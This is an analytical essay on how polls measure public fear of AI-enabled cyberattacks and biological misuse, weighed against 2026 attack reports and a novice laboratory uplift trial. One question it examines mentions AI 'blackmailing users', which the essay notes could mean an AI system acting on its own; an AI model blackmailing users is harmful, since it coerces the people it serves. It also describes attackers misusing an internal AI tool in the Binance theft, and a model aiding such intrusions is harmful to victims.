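The AI Policy Institute's poll gives little sign that listing frightening weapons raises support for regulation. In one question, the safety option involved reviews for serious risks "such as cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or threats to critical infrastructure", and it won by 69% to 19%. The next question named no weapons and compared reviewing AI models to reviewing new drugs. Safety review won by 68% to 20%.

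The comparison is imperfect because the same people answered both questions, the rival options differed, and everyone had already read about cyberattacks and bioweapons a few questions earlier. A better test would give each version to a random half of the sample. Still, the near-identical results suggest that these voters would favour reviews whether or not a pollster reminded them of particular threats.

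The wording of another question in the poll is harder to defend. It asked whether people agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it has no accurate answer. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. Agreement reached 84%, far higher than support for any of the policies that the poll presented with arguments for and against.

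In another question, 71% of voters preferred keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. The wording probably favored the first option, which mentioned enemies and also promised to maintain the country's strategic advantage. Verasight asked more neutrally about foreign nations winning the AI race and found only 33% extremely or very concerned. The two results are compatible, because people can prefer national advantage to developers' freedom without worrying much about either.

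Mentioning a foreign rival can also change people's answers to a fair question. Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. The shift is reasonable, since the situation is different, but a pollster who puts foreign adversaries at the centre of a question will probably find a more security-minded public than one who leaves them out.

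Three sponsors of these polls, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, want safeguards on AI, while a fourth, SCSP, wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Each can use evidence that the public fears a foreign or catastrophic threat. That is a good reason to distrust a headline about what voters want most, especially when the announcement leaves out the competing options. It is less reason to doubt that the public fears cyberattacks, because pollsters without these goals have found the same fear for years.

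### A fear older than ChatGPT

Since 2016, Gallup has asked Americans whether cyberterrorism is a critical threat to the country's vital interests. The question defines cyberterrorism as using computers to cause disruption or fear in society and doesn't mention AI. According to Gallup's *Cyberterrorism, Iran's Nuclear Gains Concern Americans Most* (2024), 73% considered it a critical threat in 2016 and 81% did in 2018. The share was 84% in February 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and 79% a year later.

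Most of the recorded rise therefore came before the public had heard of ChatGPT, and the figure fell during the first full year of widespread chatbot use. Cyberterrorism still ranked first among the 13 threats in the February 2024 survey, just ahead of Iran's development of nuclear weapons, at 77%. International terrorism was at 71%.

Cyberterrorism ranked high partly because large shares of Republicans, Democrats and independents all considered it a critical threat. A threat tends to get a higher national average when no party has encouraged its voters to dismiss it. Global warming, by contrast, divided Republicans and Democrats by 63 points and ranked near the bottom of the list.

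The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018 and asked about cyberattacks both with and without AI. For the general question, each person saw five risks, one at a time, drawn at random from a list of 15. GovAI defined a global risk as one that could seriously harm at least one in ten people worldwide (*Appendix B*). *Appendix C* lists the average estimate of each risk's likelihood.

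| Danger in the 2018 survey | Average estimated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% |
| Cyberattacks | 68% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% |
| Cyberattacks, as one of 13 problems with AI (worldwide) | 69% |

Respondents thus considered cyberattacks about equally likely whether or not the question was about AI. Yet they put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI as a whole at only 45%. This makes little sense, because an AI-enabled cyberattack that hurts people is a harmful consequence of AI and so can't be more likely than harmful consequences in general.

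Part of the 24-point gap may be justified, because the AI question was about harm to "large numbers of people", which could mean fewer than one in ten. But people also tend to judge a specific danger more likely than the vague category it belongs to, because it is easier to imagine, and in 2018 far more people had heard of hackers than could picture an AI disaster.

This makes Verasight's 85% harder to interpret. Many of the people concerned about "cyberattacks with AI" in 2025 would presumably have been concerned about cyberattacks anyway. The figure is good evidence that people fear cyberattacks, but weaker evidence that AI has made them more afraid. The same objection applies to job loss, because people worried about machines taking their work long before ChatGPT. Respondents to the 2018 survey put the chance of AI causing large-scale unemployment in the United States at 62%, only four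 points below their estimate for cyberattacks.

GovAI also asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage each of the 13 AI problems. When GovAI multiplied importance by likelihood for the United States, surveillance came first, cyberattacks fourth and unemployment sixth. Biological misuse was not among the 13 problems. In the general list, synthetic biology tied with AI for the lowest likelihood, but the survey took place before the Covid-19 pandemic, and many respondents may not have known what synthetic biology was.

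### When cyberterrorism dropped out of the top ten

Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of dozens of things, from corrupt officials to the flu. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), cyberterrorism ranked fourth, with 55.9% afraid or very afraid, while 49.2% feared AI replacing people in the workforce. Cyberattacks also scored higher than job loss from AI in the Verasight and GovAI surveys.

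In 2026 cyberterrorism fell behind the two AI fears that Marketplace highlighted. AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. These percentages appear in Ayhan's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of an article on the science news site Phys.org.

Terrorist attacks came tenth, at 47.3%. Cyberterrorism was outside the top ten, so it can't have scored more than that. It must have lost at least 8.6 points in a year, which looks dramatic until one compares it with other fears:

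| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Cyberterrorism | 55.9% | 47.3% or less |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| The US entering another world war | 55.3% | 58% |

Most of these fears fell by several points, including fear about relatives' health, which is unlikely to have improved that much in one year. The drop for cyberterrorism may therefore reflect how this sample answered more than how people felt about hackers.

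The two AI fears can't be compared with earlier years, because Chapman's researchers introduced their separate set of questions about AI in 2026. The news that AI had entered the top ten "for the first time" is therefore weak evidence that people had become more afraid of it. The ranks also exaggerate small differences, since fewer than five points separate third place from tenth. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, contrasts fears of AI with the fear of a loved one getting a terminal diagnosis. One AI fear scored 51.9%, against 51.8% for a loved one becoming seriously ill, and the other, that AI would hurt the economy, scored lower than both. Tangermann also quotes the Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac, who warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

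Fear about AI and politics led fear of cyberterrorism by at least 4.6 points, enough to take seriously. The lead for AI and the economy could be as small as 2.4 points. That lead isn't evidence that people fear job loss more than cyberattacks, because Chapman listed AI replacing people at work separately. Marketplace reports that this fear ranked lower, in the top 25 and just behind climate change.

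The results also don't reflect any cyberattacks after the spring of 2026, when Chapman collected the answers.

Biological warfare overtook cyberterrorism in the 2026 survey and came ninth, although the share of respondents who feared it fell by four points. It rose in the ranking only because other fears fell further, and its lead over cyberterrorism may be less than a point. Christopher Bader, one of the lead researchers, nevertheless described fear of biological warfare as growing, and suggested that this might reflect general uncertainty after a conflict with Iran had made people more afraid of war. Neither item mentions AI, so the results don't separate people who fear an enemy state's old stockpile of anthrax from those who fear a chatbot helping a terrorist.

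## AI-enabled cyberattacks recorded in 2026

Most of the polls on cyberattacks came before the autumn of 2026, when authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States began to report a surge in attacks that they linked to AI. The 85% of Americans who told Verasight in 2025 that AI cyberattacks concerned them can't have been reacting to that surge. The evidence that such attacks are common is now much better, but how many of them depended on AI is less clear. The best-documented damage is stolen data and money, not blackouts or deaths.

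### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that AI tools search faster and more thoroughly than human attackers and cost little to run. But the tools exploit no new kinds of weakness and do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

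AI can do a lot of harm by making cyberattacks cheaper, even if it gives attackers no new abilities. Suppose each attempt at an attack takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, and one in 100 succeeds and brings in $50,000. The average return is $500, so the attack loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the same attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on many small organisations that weren't previously worth targeting. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI probably won't change what attackers want but will very likely increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

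The agency had been less definite three weeks earlier. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials describe a surge in the number of software flaws companies were discovering, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The two statements may be compatible, since attacks can increase markedly and still lag far behind the discovery of flaws. However, "marked" could mean anything from a modest increase to a tenfold one.

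A surge in discovered flaws is also partly good news, because fixing them removes opportunities for attackers once users install the updates. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But David Chismon, one of the agency's senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Incident counts can't show which side AI helps more, because they include the attacks that succeeded but not the ones that AI helped to stop.

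### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has published more detailed figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The table uses monthly figures for unauthorised access from the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than a million people |
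|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The Commission gives no figure for how many of the 830 involved AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the year's breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. On October 26, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considered it likely that attackers were using AI to research and break into their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office was assessing a pattern of attacks, so its judgement can't be used to work out what share of the 830 involved AI.

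The number of reports also differs from the number of attacks. When a company hands its customer data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor's systems, both may file a report. Suspected leaks count as well as confirmed ones. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on a service run by the company Plaid, which led to breaches at about 2,200 other companies. If each of them had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more than twice October's total of 830 reports.

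Companies report a leak after they discover it, so some of October's reports may concern break-ins from the summer. Ministers and officials issued public warnings on October 6 and 9, which probably prompted some companies to check their systems. On October 8 the government asked ministries to pass information about incidents to the National Cybersecurity Office. The request may have made later incidents more visible to the government, but it didn't change what companies had to tell the Commission.

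Better reporting probably can't explain the whole rise. Companies filed 19 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in the six months from April to September, then 22 in the first 16 days of October. They are unlikely to have overlooked that many large leaks in the spring. Duplicate reports could have inflated the 22, but they would explain most of the increase only if they had become much more common in October.

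Other counts rose less steeply than the Commission's daily rate, which increased fivefold. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September. ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) reports a record number of leaks at listed companies and their subsidiaries, although that count includes data that companies simply lost.

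Data leaks in Japan since April had affected 260 million people, about twice the country's population, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). This total counts many people several times, but it leaves out leaks at banks and telecoms companies, which report to other authorities, so the true scale could be larger.

Poor security also contributed. 梅林 (2026), in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*, reports that the National Cybersecurity Office traced several cases to basic failures, such as using software that its makers no longer supported. AI could still have been a cause in those cases, because it may make it practical to search thousands of websites for an old flaw that had done no harm for years.

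### Attacks on critical infrastructure

On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns that had targeted organisations around the world since at least October. The targets were in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI used the term because an executive order from President Trump requires it.

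The word "infrastructure" could mislead people. US authorities count government offices as critical infrastructure, so the theft of records from a town hall qualifies, but many people who tell pollsters that they fear attacks on infrastructure are probably imagining a power cut. The FBI warned that attackers had targeted critical infrastructure. It didn't say that they had shut down a power station or a hospital, and it didn't name the victims or the culprits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but didn't give a number.

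In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This seems inconsistent with an FBI warning that such attacks had been going on since October, unless the NCSC mainly meant attacks that disrupt essential services.

Some outages that look like cyberattacks to users have other causes. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, failures disrupted Microsoft platforms and systems at several US agencies, including the National Security Agency. Skinner reports that officials blamed most of them on technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

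Investigators can recognise some AI-enabled attacks by their behaviour. The FBI mentions unusually fast decisions and rapid changes after a failed attempt. The NCSC calls today's tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Investigators can use these clues to spot AI operating inside a victim's network, but not a criminal's earlier use of a chatbot to choose a target or draft a convincing email, so the authorities are probably missing such uses.

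### The Binance theft

On or around October 29, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. People linked the theft to AI before anyone had published evidence. By October 30, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) had reported Eric Schiffer's warning that more AI hacking would follow. Binance released its findings four days later.

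Despite its headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the use of AI. Security experts suspected it because recent attacks had become more complex and precise. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026), published the same day, predicted that AI's main effect on such thefts would come in the near future.

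Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking "so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as Zhao blaming AI for the theft, although the quoted remark was about hacking in general. Zhao also had a reason to emphasise AI, because a company looks less careless if its attackers used a powerful new technology.

In Binance's account, AI played a smaller part. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation that began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. In September the attackers used a fake job interview to compromise another engineer's computer. They reached two more computers in October, partly by misusing one of Binance's internal AI tools, and then began moving money out.

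Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's internal AI tool was the only new element of the theft. The other steps relied on familiar tricks, and Segal said none of them required an AI model. Greig's comparison with earlier cases supports this view, since North Korean hackers had used similar tactics in dozens of attacks over five years. The group that the FBI blames for the Binance theft had already taken $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

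Segal's argument shows only that the thieves could have managed most of the operation without AI. They might still have used a chatbot to write the fake recruiter's messages, for example, and Binance would probably never find out. Segal sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so fake interviews increase demand for it, but that gives Segal no obvious reason to play down the attackers' use of AI.

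Whether this theft was an AI-enabled attack depends on how strictly one applies the definition. It qualifies if AI only has to do part of the attackers' work, as it did when they misused Binance's tool, and the full $6.3 billion could then be added to the year's losses from AI-enabled attacks. If the count includes only losses that wouldn't have occurred without AI, the theft could add nothing, because the attackers might have reached the other two computers in some other way.

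Naming a suspect was easier than establishing what technology the thieves had used. The FBI blamed a North Korean group within about two days, although North Korea denies any role. Investigators can follow cryptocurrency transfers from one account to the next because the transfers are public, but the victim has no such record of anything a thief types into an AI model on the thief's own computer.

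### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They announced the discoveries on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Criminals aren't known to have exploited the weaknesses. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and banks, governments and messaging services depend on it.

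The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but also saw no immediate threat. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

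A weakness can be mathematically important but still useless to an attacker. A computer testing a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try every key of a hypothetical cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A new method that cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would make the attack about 270 million times faster, but the same computer would still need about 40,000 years. The companies haven't disclosed how large their improvement is, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real algorithms.

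Even so, both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before their statement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it, so a medical record or a state secret may need protection against methods that don't exist yet. Other researchers may also rediscover the weaknesses or build on them, now that they know the weaknesses exist.

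### Putting a price on the attacks

The British, Japanese and American warnings don't include a total for the money lost to AI-enabled attacks, which makes a comparison with job losses difficult. Figures do exist for the Binance theft. Greig reports that the exchange and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that, according to Binance, 98% of the affected assets had been replaced by October 31, so customers seem to have avoided most of the loss.

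For a rough comparison, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI. If each worker had lost a year's pay, assumed to be $60,000, the total would be about $12.5 billion. That is twice the amount stolen from Binance, but spread over three and a half years. Many of the workers will have found new jobs within a year, and others will have been out of work for longer.

Neither figure measures what AI caused, since employers may have blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and the thieves may not have needed it. The losses also fall on different people. A large exchange can absorb a theft that would ruin a household, while a laid-off worker may fall behind on rent within weeks. Japan's data leaks are even harder to value, because most people whose addresses leak will probably lose nothing, but a few may lose their savings to a fraudster who uses their details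 to pose as their bank.

### Many moderate losses and one disaster

Of the 830 Japanese reports in October, 588 concerned leaks that affected no more than 100,000 people, and in another 197 the number was unknown. These figures help estimate how many ordinary attacks to expect next month, but they are much less useful for predicting the worst attack, because a few extreme cases can outweigh all the others. Constantin quotes Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, as saying that North Korea took roughly as much from Binance in one evening as in the previous six years. An estimate of its next theft based on the record up to September would have been far too low.

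The problem is worse for attacks that cause mass deaths or a long national blackout. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent attempts, its probability per attempt could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 AI-enabled attacks had caused no disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as 0.3% per attack. At that rate, 10,000 similar attacks the following year would cause about 30 disasters. The true risk could also be close to zero.

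Real attacks aren't independent, and most criminals want money rather than a blackout. An attacker who did want a blackout might use quite different tools and spend years preparing. Even a complete list of 2026's thefts and data leaks would therefore be of little use for estimating the chance of such an attack. That estimate requires judgements about who might attempt one and how well the defences would hold.

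## Biological misuse: public opinion, a laboratory trial and forecasts

There is no public record of anyone starting an epidemic with AI's help, so nobody can rank biological misuse by counting cases, as one can with data leaks or layoffs. The evidence comes from polls, experiments on how much AI helps people with laboratory work, and forecasts. Few people seem to think about the danger until a pollster mentions it. Forecasters consider a man-made epidemic unlikely in any given year, but one could kill enough people to outweigh far more common harms.

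### Where people expect AI to do the most good

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, concluded that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. The most striking exception was biosecurity and pandemic prevention, where respondents expected AI to do the most good.

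*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each country. Respondents said how they expected AI to change each area over the next five years. Each area's score is the share who expect AI to make it better minus the share who expect AI to make it worse, so if 45% expect improvement and 25% expect deterioration, the score is +20. Someone who thinks AI will both speed up vaccine research and help a terrorist has to decide which effect is larger, and the score doesn't show that this person was worried.

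The label also joins two subjects. "Biosecurity" includes protection against deliberate attacks, while "pandemic prevention" probably reminded most people of Covid-19. A respondent who had never heard of AI-assisted bioweapons could easily have read the whole item as a question about medicine. Many people are optimistic about AI's use in medicine. In the Anthropic survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI.

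For Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), a Swedish follow-up produced with Seismic, 2,013 people answered the same kind of question in March 2026. They expected AI to make war and terrorism worse, but healthcare was one of the few areas where they expected it to help. A biological attack is both an act of terrorism and a health emergency, so people could be optimistic or pessimistic about AI's effect on it depending on which of these a pollster's label brings to mind. Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Unemployment scored about −30 among both men and women, although women were more pessimistic than men on nearly every other subject.

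Respondents in the five-country survey also rated biosecurity and pandemic prevention as less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI. This fits the wider decline in concern about infectious diseases reported in Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), which covers 25 countries. People who no longer worry much about pandemics have little reason to consider whether AI could help someone cause one.

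Few people seem to raise biological misuse of AI themselves, either. It was missing from the list of common concerns in the study Travis M. described. Yet 48% of Americans told Chapman University in 2026 that they feared biological warfare, so people may not connect that fear with AI.

### When a pollster mentions weapons

People answer very differently when the question names the danger. In September 2025, the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 US adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". In the results, published in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% no and 20% were unsure, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Among the 1,700 registered voters, 66% said yes.

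Demand Progress, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, can fairly say that most Americans think AI could be dangerous, but not that most worry about AI-assisted bioweapons. The question gives five examples of dangerous uses, and respondents only had to find one believable. Someone who had read about online extortion and had never thought about bioweapons would say yes. Even the blackmail example isn't necessarily misuse, because "blackmailing users" could describe either a criminal with a chatbot or an AI system acting on its own.

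If everyone answered consistently, at most 63% thought AI could help develop biological weapons, because anyone who thought so should have said yes. The true share could be far lower. The AI Policy Institute's question about testing AI models has the same weakness, because it mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons together.

The question is also only about what *could* happen, so the 63% includes any respondents who think a chatbot could help a terrorist but consider it very unlikely and worry about other problems instead.

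Naming a danger changes people's answers partly because they don't have to think of it themselves. When people are asked in general terms about AI and biosecurity, they draw on whatever they already associate with the subject, such as vaccines or Covid, whereas a question about biological weapons only requires them to judge whether the idea is plausible. Job loss showed a similar gap between Pew's open-ended question and Anthropic's list, but the gap is probably wider for biological misuse, because most people know somebody who has lost a job and almost nobody knows a victim of a biological attack.

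Another question in the Demand Progress poll asked whether people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold the companies liable, or whether Congress should protect the companies. The option to protect companies included the example of an AI service helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon. 20% chose protection and 59% chose liability. The example probably reduced support for protecting companies, much like the loaded wording in the Blue Rose Research survey.

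### Weapons against jobs and children

A test of campaign messages comes closer to a ranking. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to learn which AI risks would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling.

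Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with what Trippenbach and colleagues call modest engagement, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about human extinction came last.

The weapons theme placed third out of six, which suggests that people have some interest in it. But the theme isn't limited to biology, so nuclear weapons may account for much of its appeal. The test also measured persuasion, which can differ from fear. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

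Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response to catastrophic risks with findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and respond more to things that relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible for biological misuse too, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations hold for AI. A simpler explanation may be that people have heard a lot about layoffs and very little about biosecurity.

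None of this shows whether the public is wrong. That depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. If AI gives would-be attackers almost no uplift, people are right to think about other things. A chatbot that answers a difficult question about viruses provides little uplift if the answer is easy to find online or the person asking lacks the skill to use it.

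### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless research virus.

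The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had the companies' safety filters switched off, so refusals shouldn't explain a poor result. Staff who assessed the work didn't know which group a participant was in. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The researchers had registered it in advance, which prevented them from choosing a more flattering one later.

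| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two more successes would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that interval is consistent with 1.6% to 17% succeeding with it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold improvement but only weak evidence against a doubling.

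The uncertainty is so large because the work was harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, a trial of this size has only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore too uncertain to conclude that AI doesn't help novices make viruses.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined results across tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their model, the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

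Among all participants, the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers left out people who had missed too many sessions, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. For example, if AI kept struggling participants from giving up, the remaining groups would differ in ability as well as in access to AI.

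Over the weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Much laboratory skill is physical, and it may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The AI models gave wrong answers that novices had trouble recognising. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

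The trial's two funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that make the models, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats. The companies would benefit from a finding that their products are harmless, but Sentinel Bio had no such interest. The forum had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind assessment make it hard to see how a funder could have influenced the main result.

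### Newer models and trained users

The trial ended in August 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then and could make fewer of the mistakes that misled the participants. People have also had more practice with AI. The trial's participants received four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

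The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is more alarmed. Its *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. That doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out. AI models are best at text, and a plan that impresses a reader can still fail in the laboratory. But a better plan could greatly help someone who already has the practical skills.

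The larger gap in the evidence concerns trained users. A biologist can spot a wrong answer, ask a sharper follow-up question and do the physical work, so AI might help experts more than novices. It could also help them less, since they already know much of what it would tell them. A small proportional gain for experts could still matter more than a large one for novices, who would nearly always fail anyway. If AI tripled a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add two successes per 1,000 attempts, while raising an expert's chance from 20% to 30% would add 100.

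The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and they completed separate tasks without having to connect them into a single project. An attacker would also have to get the equipment and avoid the police, but wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

No trial can measure how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether anyone stops them, so researchers have turned to forecasts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that forecasters in a 2022 tournament considered biological risk less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament ended in October, a month before ChatGPT was released, so its results are of little use for judging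 how AI has affected biological risk since then.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specifically about AI, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The experts' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

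Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. Someone who expected AI to pass the test in 2032 may have pictured a world in which AI was also much better at everything else. After learning that a 2025 model had passed, that person could decide either that the danger was closer than it had seemed or that the test was a poor guide to danger.

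In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the laboratory trial's results came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%, though their group was small.

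Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A high test score evidently translated into less practical help than they had assumed.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. Such a small change can be reasonable, even though most of them had badly misjudged the trial, because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues also counted accidents, such as a leak from a research laboratory, which could happen without any help from AI.

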